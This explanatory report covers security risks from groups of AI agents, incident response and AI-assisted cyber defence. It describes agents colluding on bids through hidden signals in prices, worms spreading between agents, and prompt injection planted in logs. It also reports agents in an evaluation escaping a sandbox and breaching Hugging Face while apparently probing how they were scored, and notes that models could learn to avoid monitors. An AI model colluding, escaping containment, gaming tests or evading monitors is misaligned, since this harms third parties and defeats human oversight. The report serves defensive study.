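Agents can also cause harm by coordinating with each other. Suppose two suppliers use agents to bid for the company's paper order. If the agents take turns offering the lower price and keep both bids high, each bid can look reasonable by itself. The company then overpays, even though nobody has broken into its systems.

The agents might coordinate openly or hide signals in ordinary text, a technique called steganography. A price can also carry a signal. The cents in €412.37 could have any of 100 values, enough for one agent to tell another whose turn it is to win. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* warns that some hidden coordination may be indistinguishable from harmless conversation, even to an overseer who can read every message.

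Two agents running on the same model might quote the same high price without exchanging any signals, so researchers need a way to separate collusion from coincidence. *Colosseum* (2026) compares groups of agents that have a secret channel with groups that have none, and examines whether an AI judge is enough to detect collusion. A difference in behaviour between the two kinds of group is much better evidence of collusion than suspicious-looking messages.

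Collusion doesn't require language models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes pricing algorithms in Germany's retail petrol market among its case studies. But evidence of collusion between today's AI agents in ordinary business is thin, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* explicitly covers threats that such systems make possible but that people haven't yet widely observed. Worms deserve more of a company's attention for now, because researchers have demonstrated them on real agent products.

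For the paper order, checking results is probably more useful than searching messages for secret codes. The company could compare the winning price with a quote from a supplier outside the system. It could also accept bids only in whole euros and in a fixed format, which would leave agents fewer ways to send signals, although they could still coordinate through the bids themselves.

### Errors that grow without an attacker

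Suppose an agent that reads invoices gets the amount wrong on 1% of them, for example by reading €480 as €4,800. If an approving agent compares each amount with the original invoice and catches 80% of these mistakes, 0.2% of invoices go through with the wrong amount. If the approver receives only the first agent's summary, it might catch 10% of the mistakes, and 0.9% of invoices would go through wrong. A third agent that reads both reports could make matters worse, because the first two appear to agree. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a second agent is useful only if it checks something the first one could not change.

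*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracks how an error spreads through a group of agents by planting one in the first agent's instructions and measuring the share of agents that have adopted it after each message. In chain workflows, the error advances one agent at a time. When an agent receives messages from several others, repeated mentions of the error reinforce each other.

A later agent may correct an earlier agent's errors, so errors don't always grow. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) proposes an amplification factor for a whole chain of agents, which is above 1 when errors increase along the chain and below 1 when they fade. This factor resembles R in the spread model, but it measures how inaccurate the agents' output becomes rather than how many agents an attack has reached.

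In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which systems would be vulnerable by measuring how individual agents responded to errors in their input and combining these measurements according to how the agents were connected. The experiments covered six workflows, ten sets of knowledge and reasoning tasks, and three Qwen base models.

The method ranked the conditions by vulnerability fairly accurately, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Predicting the outcome directly by regression gave only 0.47. A company could use the same idea by sending each of its agents faulty messages and recording whether the agent repeats, worsens or corrects the mistake. The method would still need testing on tasks like payments, where an error changes records as well as an answer.

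### Why safe agents can form an unsafe system

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls the security of agent groups "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. It attributes this to features such as private information, connections that amplify small disturbances, and shared data that agents use both to coordinate and to attack.

The purchasing team can fail in the same way as the two sessions that shared a memory. The reader and the payer each satisfy Meta's Rule of Two, so a security review that examines one agent at a time would approve both. But the team as a whole violates the rule if the reader can send free text to the payer through the orchestrator.

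Other failures don't involve a hostile message. Hammond and colleagues list miscoordination, conflict, collusion, network effects and problems of trust among their categories of risk. For example, two agents might each notice that the office is short of paper and order more, so the company buys twice as much as it needs. Neither agent has malfunctioned, and stricter permissions would not necessarily prevent the duplicate order. The agents need a shared record of pending orders.

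The claim that nobody can predict a group's behaviour by analysing its members in isolation is probably too strong for ordinary errors. Yu and colleagues predicted much of the variation by testing how individual agents respond to bad inputs and then accounting for the connections between agents. A test with only clean inputs would miss those responses. Collusion is harder to predict, because agents may coordinate only when they meet a willing partner.

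### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Isolation has some of the best results. The table shows what happened to the OpenClaw worm in tests with four models. "Command restrictions" means the agent could run only a short list of harmless commands, or none. In the sandbox, the agent's tools ran in a temporary container, and any changes they made to its settings disappeared when the session ended.

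| Protection | Worm saved itself | Ran its commands | Passed itself on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Command restrictions | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Command restrictions stopped the immediate damage, but agents could still infect others, so a company that checked only for malicious commands would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem. The sandbox stopped the worm completely because the worm needed to change a permanent file. It might be less effective against an attack like Lee and Tiwari's, whose text can pass from one message to the next without changing any settings. Sandboxes can also fail, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites the agents that escaped an OpenAI evaluation sandbox in 2026 and reached Hugging Face's systems.

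Few users seem to have turned these protections on. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub. None enabled the sandbox, and only three restricted commands. Public files may not represent how private companies configure OpenClaw, but the result is a good reason to enable the sandbox by default.

Typed messages restrict what one agent can send another, as the earlier form did with its fixed fields for an invoice's details. Zha and Wang propose a similar restriction for memory, so that free-form summaries can't enter trusted records. They combine it with locked settings files and fewer permissions for any agent that has read outside text, and report that the combination blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated. They also give a formal proof that it prevents a worm from persisting. The proof depends on the software tracking outside text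 correctly through every file and message. The combined result doesn't show how much typed memory contributes alone.

Provenance labels record where text came from. Lee and Tiwari tested a simple version by placing the sending agent's name before each message, which reduced the attack's success by only 5%. Combining the labels with special marks between words stopped every attack they tried. However, they wrote those attacks by hand, and one change to the wording had already defeated the marks on their own. A model can still follow instructions in accurately labeled text, so labels are likely to work better when ordinary software enforces them, as CaMeL's policies do.

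Written security instructions to the agent have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues added three levels of instructions from real OpenClaw users. The strictest, which prohibited the agent from ever changing its own settings because of a message or an add-on, reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 37%. With five contacts, that still gives an R of about 1.9.

Monitors look for hostile content before another agent acts on it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built one for agent cards that checks the format, searches for suspicious wording and then uses a language model to judge the meaning. With the best judge, it caught 97.0% of attacks that the researchers inserted into real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On a separate set of artificial cards, it caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of attacks, depending on which of nine models was the judge.

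Even a low rate of false alarms can be a burden. If 10 of 1,000 cards are hostile, the best monitor would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 17 harmless cards, so most of its alarms would be false. That is manageable for cards, which a company might check once, but would be much harder for thousands of messages a day. Monitors can also miss obvious harm. Triedman and colleagues tried to use GPT-4o-mini to identify successful attacks in their logs, and it missed far too many.

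A circuit breaker cuts an agent's connections when it crosses some limit, such as contacting ten new agents in a minute. This reduces *c*, and unlike a monitor, the breaker doesn't have to recognise hostile text. Zhang and colleagues did not test one, but their projections suggest how far it would need to cut contacts. If people cleaned half of the infected agents in every round, the worm would still settle at 37% to 58% of the network when each agent had five contacts per round, but it would be stopped if each had one. A fast breaker could therefore be valuable, although an attacker might trigger it to stop legitimate payments.

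For the purchasing team, it makes sense to start with a sandbox and a typed form between the reader and the payer, because neither requires anyone to judge whether a sentence is hostile. Monitors and labels can then catch some of what gets past them.

### What the frameworks ask for and leave blank

The Five Eyes agencies, in the edition from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access. This limits the damage from any one compromised agent. They also note that some systems can create their own sub-agents. A company's review of its purchasing agents' permissions might therefore miss an agent created afterwards, so the limits have to apply automatically to any agent that another one creates.

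NIST's multi-agent overlay is still only a proposed use case on the agency's project page. It would have to explain how the control catalogue's existing information-flow restrictions apply to agents, for example which agents may contact each other, when free text is acceptable and how quickly the company must be able to disconnect an agent.

The protocols also leave gaps. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, the A2A specification has no rules for deciding whether a card is trustworthy beyond checking its format. AGNTCY, which develops identity software for agents, says that neither A2A nor MCP specifies what should happen when an agent needs authority it doesn't have. A false error report exploits this situation. A safe system would stop and ask a person, but an orchestrator that is free to improvise may look for another agent with the missing permission.

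A company can test some of this without waiting for an overlay. It could place a harmless but distinctive false statement in a test email, run a copy of the purchasing team, and count how many agents repeat the statement or act on it. Repeating the test with different wordings would give a rough estimate of *p*, and the message logs would give *c*. The method covers only the company's own systems, because the company can't see where a message goes after it reaches a supplier's agent, and A2A's hop-by-hop authentication won't show where a reply originated.

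## Detecting and responding to incidents involving agents

Some attacks will get past these protections, so a company also needs a plan for responding to them. Suppose it has gone back to a single purchasing assistant, which has just paid the false €480 invoice for printer paper. The invoice email also led the assistant to save a note that this supplier's invoices don't need a matching order. The manager approves a new €500 grant each week, and over the next two weeks the assistant pays two more false invoices. By the time a clerk notices that no paper has arrived, the company has lost €1,440.

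### Spotting a payment that looks normal

Security teams usually watch networks, computers and logins for signs of a break-in. They would find none here, because the assistant used its own account and had permission to make each payment. More than 400 people discussed such problems in May 2026 at the workshop described in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), Internal Report (IR) 8621. Ordinary monitoring may miss prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Participants therefore wanted records of what happens inside an AI system between receiving a request and acting on it.

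The company could have caught this fraud more simply, with an alert for any payment made without a recent order lookup. The assistant normally looks up the matching order before it pays an invoice, but the hostile email instructed it not to, so the alert would have gone off at the first €480 payment. This check needs only the accounting program's log, and nobody has to judge the wording of an email. It would still miss a case where the assistant looked up the order, found nothing and paid anyway.

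### Stopping the payments without losing the evidence

The company's first job is to stop more money from leaving. It can shut the assistant down, or block the assistant's payments at the payment service and let it keep reading invoices. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with incidents, advises companies to plan for such choices before an incident. He suggests a decision tree that covers what the company can isolate without breaking its operations and how much harm doing nothing would cause. He also recommends a list of every account, key and delegation token the agent uses.

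Blocking payments at the payment service is the better first step. It takes effect at once, even if the assistant has an unexpired token. Participants in the NIST workshop pointed out that disconnecting the computer that runs the assistant may not be enough, because an agent can act through several connected services.

The company should then copy the assistant's memory, settings and recent inputs before anyone cleans up. If the assistant runs in a temporary container, switching it off may destroy the only copy of those inputs.

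Disabling the assistant's login prevents new actions under that login but does not undo earlier ones. The bank may be unable to recover the €1,440. The note is still in memory, so the assistant could pay the next false invoice too if it is given a new login. It may also have told the supplier that the invoices were correct, or passed the false rule to another agent.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder and chief operating officer of the security vendor Mitiga recommends searching for anything an incident left behind, such as newly authorised applications, changes to stored code, notes for other agents and webhooks (automatic messages from one program to another). Some of these can keep working after the company has disabled the agent's account.

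### The records an investigator needs

The clerk knows which payments were wrong, but not why the assistant made them. To find out, an investigator needs five kinds of record.

| Record | What it shows in this case | Where it should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The manager's request, the standing instructions and the saved note | The software around the model |
| Retrieved content | The full text of the email and invoices, with their sources | The software around the model |
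| Tool calls | The payments, any refused requests and the missing order lookups | The payment service and accounting program |
| Identities | The assistant's account, the manager it acted for and the tokens it used | The authorisation server |
| Approvals | The terms of each grant and the text the manager saw | The approval software |

With these records, the investigator can trace the third payment to the note, and the note to the email from two weeks earlier. Without the retrieved content, she would find the note but not its source. The records also need a shared task number, or she must match them by time, which is difficult when an agent handles several invoices at once.

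Repeating the request may produce a different result, so the company should also save the exact text and the model version. Some of this information may belong to the assistant's vendor or a cloud provider. Workshop participants recommended contracts with audit rights, deadlines for reporting incidents and commitments to provide evidence. A company that first asks for the records after a fraud has much less bargaining power.

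The records must be kept where the agent can't access them. An agent that can edit its logs might erase evidence because an attacker asked it to, or because it treated old logs as clutter. In their October practices, US agencies ask organisations to prevent agents from accessing or interfering with monitoring processes and logs, and to keep time-stamped logs that resist tampering, according to the National Law Review. The payment service can protect its own log by writing it under an account the assistant doesn't have. The assistant's explanation is much weaker evidence than that log, because the model may still have had the hostile text in its input when it wrote the explanation.

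Logs also create risks. If the investigator asks another model to summarise them, the fraudster's email becomes part of that model's input too. Full prompts also contain prices, personal details and perhaps passwords. MeriTalk reports that the workshop's participants recognised this conflict between keeping evidence and protecting sensitive information. One reasonable compromise is to keep the records of payments and identities for a year or more, but restrict access to the full text and delete it sooner unless there is an investigation.

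### When is it safe to restart?

The company could restore the assistant's memory from a backup made before the first hostile email, or delete every note based on outside text. It should also compare the supplier records with a trusted copy. The agencies recommend replaying an incident to confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught it.

A replay in which the incident does not recur is stronger evidence that the fix works if the payment service now rejects invoices without an order than if the company has only given the model a new instruction. Someone should then record the remaining risks and decide whether the assistant may pay invoices again.

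### How NIST plans to revise SP 800-61

NIST's general guide to incident response is Special Publication 800-61, first published in 2004. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, April 2025), is a profile of the Cybersecurity Framework for organisations' incident response teams. In its life cycle model, NIST treats the framework's Govern, Identify and Protect functions as broader preparation that takes place outside the response to any one incident.

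NIST now plans to adapt the guide to AI. At the May workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories. "AI under attack" covers attacks on the security of an AI system, such as prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm that an AI system causes in other ways, such as helping a criminal, making up facts or gaming a badly chosen target. Under the plan in IR 8621, Part A of the revised guidance would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST has set no deadlines.

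The printer paper fraud belongs in Part A, and Part B would cover the earlier example of an assistant that pays disputed invoices to reduce the number overdue. But the clerk who finds a wrong payment can't tell which has happened. In both cases, the company has to block payments, save the evidence and look for other losses, so it would make sense for the two parts to share these first steps and separate only when the investigator knows the cause.

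McGregor argued in slides for the workshop that misuse of a hosted model becomes a security incident if the model wasn't supposed to serve the request. By that test, the employee who splits an €18,000 purchase into two orders may be misusing the assistant or breaching its security, depending on whether the company had a rule against it. Nelson (2026) asked in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* which actual incidents justified new guidance, and Hugging Face provided an example two months later.

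### What counts as an "SI control incident"?

In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which gives voluntary advice for a narrower set of cases. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

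The agencies define an SI control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the agent's task or keep the agent under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An AI system is the source of a control incident, unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target.

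The printer paper fraud isn't a control incident. The agencies count actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed, because the instruction came from an attacker. Another unauthorised payment, such as paying disputed invoices to meet a target, could qualify if it broke a rule the company had set or clearly implied. If the assistant obeyed the fraudster's email and then, without being told to, altered a purchase order to make the payment look correct, only the alteration would be uninstructed.

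The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They leave "significant" undefined and list severity scores as future work, so two companies could report the same event differently.

The ten practices follow five stages:

- **Prepare:** restrict agents' access, network connections and messages to one another, and rehearse a shutdown. Operators should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often.
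- **Detect:** monitor the model, the software around it, the computers and the network. Canaries, which are harmless tripwires, can reveal an agent outside its boundary.
- **Respond:** save the evidence, including refused tool calls, and have people check the main facts. Operators should stop the affected agents and pause similar ones.
- **Recover:** rebuild from verified copies and test the monitors and shutdown controls before restarting.
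- **Report:** inform affected parties throughout the incident, meet any legal reporting duties, and share lessons with the government and the public.

When developers retrain a model after an incident, they should avoid changes that reinforce the behaviour behind it or make that behaviour harder to detect. For example, if a developer penalises a model only when a monitor catches it, the model might learn to avoid the monitor.

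### Do the practices neglect the victims?

Mitiga's executive praises the agencies for applying incident response to a new kind of failure, but he thinks they wrote for the wrong audience. By his count, four AI developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. None of the organisations he lists as victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also objects that the agencies' monitoring layers leave out identity, including the tokens and service accounts that a deployed agent uses to act.

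His company has a commercial interest in persuading businesses to monitor more. His argument about victims is only partly right. The agencies tell developers to set up a channel for reports from third parties, to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, and to share timelines and transcripts. They don't tell victims how to respond, but SP 800-61 already covers intrusions, whether a person or an agent carried them out.

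The objection about identity logs is stronger. The practices do include limiting access and revoking credentials, but a company that rents its agent from a vendor may be unable to monitor the model or the software around it. The company's own identity and payment logs may be its only evidence outside the vendor's control.

He also warns that companies delete logs too soon, often after 90 days. He writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, which under a 90-day limit would have left six days to save the oldest records. Google took about four months to confirm another breach, and by then its oldest records would have been deleted.

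### Hugging Face and the limits of classification

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company later counted more than 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).

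Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents had been taking part in an evaluation. They also attacked a customer of the computing company Modal Labs, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*.

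By late July, Hugging Face had published its findings in a 23-page report and OpenAI in a short update, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI (2026) also brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, as outside reviewers. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reported that their main aim seemed instead to be learning how the scoring worked.

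On either explanation, the event was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. For OpenAI, it also fits the agencies' definition of a control incident, published three months later, because an operator that sets an agent a test hasn't directed it to attack another company. OpenAI used the older vocabulary, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident", as quoted in Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026).

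The event fits the two categories from the May workshop less well. Raunak and Cihon's working definition of an attack covers the AI system itself, systems it enables or creates, and information stored on them. For OpenAI, Hugging Face's servers were none of these. Their second category covers harm "aside from compromise of security properties", but the main harm was a security breach. If that phrase refers only to the security of the AI system that misbehaved, the event belongs in the second category. NIST should make that meaning explicit in Part B, because otherwise neither part might cover an agent that breaks into a third party's computers.

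Hugging Face had to respond to a breach before anyone could settle how to classify it. The company removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines, began replacing credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). It also used language models to reconstruct the attack from its logs. Commercial models refused some of the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company ran GLM 5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own computers. It advised other defenders to have a similar model ready before an incident.

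## Using AI for cyber defence

Hugging Face used a language model to reconstruct an attack from its logs, an example of what NIST's profile calls *Defend*. Security teams also use AI to sort alerts, repair software and respond to attacks. In tests, these tools have saved analysts time and found previously unknown flaws, but they have also dismissed real attacks and produced repairs that only seemed to work.

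### What the *Defend* column proposes

Megas and colleagues sort the opportunities into four groups:

- mission assurance, such as checking that systems still have their approved settings, or deciding which ones to restore first after an attack
- prediction, such as warning which flaws attackers are likely to exploit
- investigation, such as spotting unusual behaviour by staff or machines
- response, such as locking down a system, drafting an incident report or training staff with simulated attacks.

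The profile claims in at least six rows, in almost the same words, that AI spots unusual patterns faster than other tools. None of those rows gives a measurement, and a fast detector can still be wrong. In the more careful considerations next to these claims, Megas and colleagues want people to review AI's analysis of suspicious events to avoid "noise chasing", and companies to set confidence thresholds that an AI output must reach before anyone acts on it. They also advise checking that a tool is mature enough for its purpose before deploying it.

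The column gives priority 1 to sorting and checking incident reports (RS.MA-02) and priority 3 to containing incidents (RS.MI-01). That order suits a cautious company because an analyst can ignore a bad recommendation, but a bad action may shut something down before the analyst can step in.

Paperwork is an even safer place to start using AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* describes an August 2026 NIST draft with sample prompts for comparing a company's policies with the outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework. The model labels each area as aligned, partially aligned, misaligned or not addressed. NIST wants qualified staff to review the output every time. It also tells companies to check a tool's data-retention and access settings before giving it sensitive documents, since a list of a company's security gaps would be very useful to an attacker.

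### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's systems record 1,000,000 events in a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 10 of them belong to attacks. A detector flags 99% of the attack events and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

The analysts receive about 1,010 alarms, and only 10 of them are real. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore about 1%, even though the detector sounds almost perfect. This is the base-rate problem: when attacks are very rare, a tiny error rate on harmless events produces far more alarms than the attacks do. In general, if *b* is the share of events that are attacks, *s* the share of attacks the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless events it flags, then

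chance that an alarm is real = *s* × *b* ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Catching every attack instead of 99% of them would barely change the result. For half of the alarms to be real, the company would have to cut *f* from 0.1% to about 0.001%, or a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000.

Checking 1,010 alarms at ten minutes each takes 168 hours, or a day's work for 21 people. Large security teams process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and almost none turn out to be confirmed break-ins, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). Analysts under that pressure skim alerts. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the breach at the US retailer Target, where the attack succeeded even though security products had raised alerts.

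### What a language model can add

A language model would be too slow and expensive to run on all 1,000,000 events, but it can examine the 1,010 alarms using context that the detector lacks. For example, *CORTEX* lists a pattern in which two logins occur more than 500 miles apart with too little time to travel between them. When this pattern triggers an alarm, a model can look up whether the employee was on call, whether the company owns both devices, and what each login was used for, and then explain its conclusion to an analyst.

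*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this arrangement in two-day runs that included harmless surprises, such as a holiday, a reorganisation and the launch of a new service. For each alert, the model received up to 25 related events and background such as the person's role and usual hours. It closed about 90% of the false alarms, reducing them from 32.7 a day to about 3. But it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts where the evidence it received included part of an attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the detector had caught disappeared from the analysts' queue.

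In the earlier example, those rates would leave about 100 false alarms and five or six real ones. The share of real alarms would rise from 1% to about 5%, and the analysts could finish in a tenth of the time. The company would also miss around four attacks that its detector had already found.

Other tests report much better results. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98% of alerts correctly on one dataset and 97.1% on another. But half of the alerts in the first dataset were real attacks, a far higher share than in a normal queue. The second dataset contained only five attacks, and GPT-5 caught four, a result compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to over 99%. Both GPT-5 and the Claude model in the study are now more than a year old, but newer models would also need a larger test.

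Benchmarks also differ in how the model gets its evidence. Some give it an alert and a preselected file of network traffic. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduces a benchmark in which the model starts from one alert and has to search the company's logs itself. This is closer to an analyst's job, where much of the difficulty is knowing what to look for.

Speed, cost and privacy also limit the method. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) warns that cloud-hosted models can respond too slowly during an incident, become expensive at high volumes, and conflict with rules on where data may be stored. Long written reasoning improves accuracy but adds delay, while very short reasoning leaves an analyst with little to check.

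### Do analysts work better with AI help?

The best direct evidence comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which compared analysts who had an AI agent's help with a control group. Both groups sorted emails that employees had reported as phishing. The agent put the queue in order and explained its verdicts. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate by the study's measure.

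Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and "up to" refers to the best result rather than a typical one. Random assignment still makes the trial more convincing than the usual vendor claim. Reported emails are also an easier case than raw network events, because an employee has already flagged each one as suspicious.

The analysts spent 53% more time on malicious emails and did not simply approve the agent's verdict when it called an email malicious, which is reassuring. However, accepting a wrong "harmless" verdict is more dangerous than accepting a wrong "malicious" one, because analysts will usually discover the second error when they investigate the email, and nobody investigates an email marked harmless.

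A company should therefore let a model rank alerts before it lets the model close them. If there are too many alerts to read, the company might let the model close a few well-understood types automatically. Checking a random sample of closed alerts is a weak safeguard. In the example above, the model would close about 900 alerts, around four of them attacks, so a sample of 50 would have only about a one in five chance of including an attack. A better safeguard would be to plant harmless imitations of attacks regularly and count how many the model closes.

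### Finding flaws before attackers do

Defenders can also use AI to remove the flaws that attackers exploit. The August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, provides a useful baseline. Seven teams built systems that spent about 143 hours looking for and repairing flaws in real open-source programs without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the systems' code and results.

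Most of the systems combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique in which a program is run on huge numbers of altered inputs to see which ones make it crash. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, fuzzing alone found 34 of them. The teams' systems together found 22 of the other 29. Language models helped most when the flaw was in a recent change to the code, or when an input had to follow a complicated format that random alterations would almost never produce. The systems did poorly on problems that took several exact steps, such as working backwards through encryption.

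Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to reliability, so the scores are a limited measure of skill at finding flaws. One large program, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably crashed two of the systems. A company using such tools should expect to spend much of its effort on making them run reliably.

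Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models, or about $2,500 for each of the 53 projects. No team spent its full budget, and Zhang and colleagues describe the budgets as hundreds of dollars per challenge. Such amounts are cheap for a large software company but a lot for a volunteer who maintains a free program.

### Reported, confirmed and patched

Claims about AI and software flaws often mix several achievements. The competition provides an example of each.

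| Stage | What it means | Result in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | Someone, or a tool, flags code as possibly unsafe | 5 of 13 reports that the organisers sent to the teams were deliberately false |
| Confirmed | An input makes the program crash or misbehave | The teams found 25 flaws that nobody had planted |
| Patched | New code removes the flaw | The systems patched 12 of those 25 |
| Checked | Experts agree that the patch fixes the cause and breaks nothing else | 33 of 53 patches from one general coding agent passed |

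The last row comes from another test by Zhang and colleagues, who gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, the inputs that triggered the 63 planted flaws. It produced patches for 53 that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the program's own tests. Experts rejected 20 of these (38%), compared with 46% for a simpler agent. Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom, for example by limiting how many times an endless loop could run. Another stopped a crash in an image program but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

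The two highest-scoring competition systems did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. Methods that seem to help include testing a patch against several crashing inputs, fuzzing the program again afterwards and having a model criticise the patch. These figures come from models available in 2025, so current models may make fewer mistakes. A program's automatic tests can still miss mistakes, however, because they cover only what somebody thought to check.

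Expert time cost more than the language model. Claude Code's model usage cost $119.53, or less than $4 per correct patch. One person then spent a week checking the patches, roughly 45 minutes per flaw. If AI makes patches almost free, maintainers could receive far more than they can review.

The competition's scoring penalised wasted time only lightly. A system that was wrong half the time lost about 6% of its points on that challenge, whereas a volunteer would probably stop reading reports from someone who was wrong that often.

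Results outside the competition are more modest so far. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven systems were largely unusable by anyone else, because each depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. The researchers adapted the winning system to run locally and found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, three of them severe. This is evidence that the method works on real software, although several of the researchers also co-wrote the competition study, and the figure does not include repairs.

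AI companies' announcements need the same scrutiny. If an AI company reports finding thousands of flaws, a buyer should ask how many the maintainers confirmed, how many have a released patch and who checked the results. A patch protects the company with the purchasing assistant only after that company installs it.

### When should software act by itself?

Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Automatic responses are faster, but they cause harm when they are wrong. With the detector from the earlier example, disconnecting every computer that raised an alarm would cut off 1,000 healthy machines to contain 10 attacks.

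A simple rule compares the two costs. Let *W* be the harm from acting wrongly, and *L* the extra loss from waiting for a person when the attack is real. Acting at once is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds

*W* ÷ (*W* + *L*)

The amounts below are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the action.

| Automatic action | *W* | *L* | Act if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
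| Make an employee log in again | €10 | €2,000 | 0.5% |
| Block the assistant's payments for an hour | €50 | €500 | 9% |
| Shut down the ordering system | €50,000 | €100,000 | 33% |

A raw alarm has a 1% chance of being real, which justifies only the login. Sorting by a language model raises the chance to about 5%, which is still too low to justify blocking payments. The company could gather more evidence, or make the action cheaper, for example by holding only payments above €200. It could also reduce *L* by having someone on duty at night, since automation prevents only the loss that would occur before a person could act.

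The rule requires a realistic estimate of the chance that an alarm is real. Alarms with a 95% confidence score may be real half the time, so the company should compare past scores with what happened before it uses them as thresholds.

Megas and colleagues also tell organisations to decide in advance when to switch off an AI system's autonomy, and to have a trusted earlier version of a defensive model ready in case the current one fails. They suggest reserving computing power for defensive AI during incidents. Otherwise, an attacker who overloads an organisation's systems might also slow its defence.

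### Logs that an attacker helped to write

A defensive agent has to read text written by attackers. If someone tries to log in with a false username, the log records whatever they typed. Attackers can also choose the file names, email subjects and browser user-agent strings that end up in logs.

AI agents that read logs are exposed to indirect prompt injection because attackers can write some of the logged text. An attacker might attempt to log in with a username that instructs the agent to ignore all activity from the attacker's address. The login fails, but the agent may follow the instruction when it reads the username in the log. A defensive agent is an attractive target because it often has permission to close alerts, change firewall rules or disable accounts.

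An attacker can also mislead the agent without giving it any instruction. For example, he might copy the company's files at two in the morning with a program called "approved-quarterly-backup". The name is a false explanation, not an instruction, so a filter that checks for instructions would not catch it. In the *Dynamic Reasoning* tests, the model received up to 400 characters of content from each event, which is enough for a detailed false explanation. Megas and colleagues include the manipulation of agents among the threats that can mislead defensive systems.

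An attacker could also do the opposite and make ordinary activity look like an attack, so that the agent disables the finance director's account just before a deadline.

The best protection is to check an explanation against a source the attacker can't edit. If a log entry mentions an approved backup, the software should look for it in the company's schedule. A company could also let text from outside raise an alert's severity but never lower it. This rule stops attackers from using false explanations to get alerts closed, but they could exploit it by creating thousands of alarming log entries to hide a real one.

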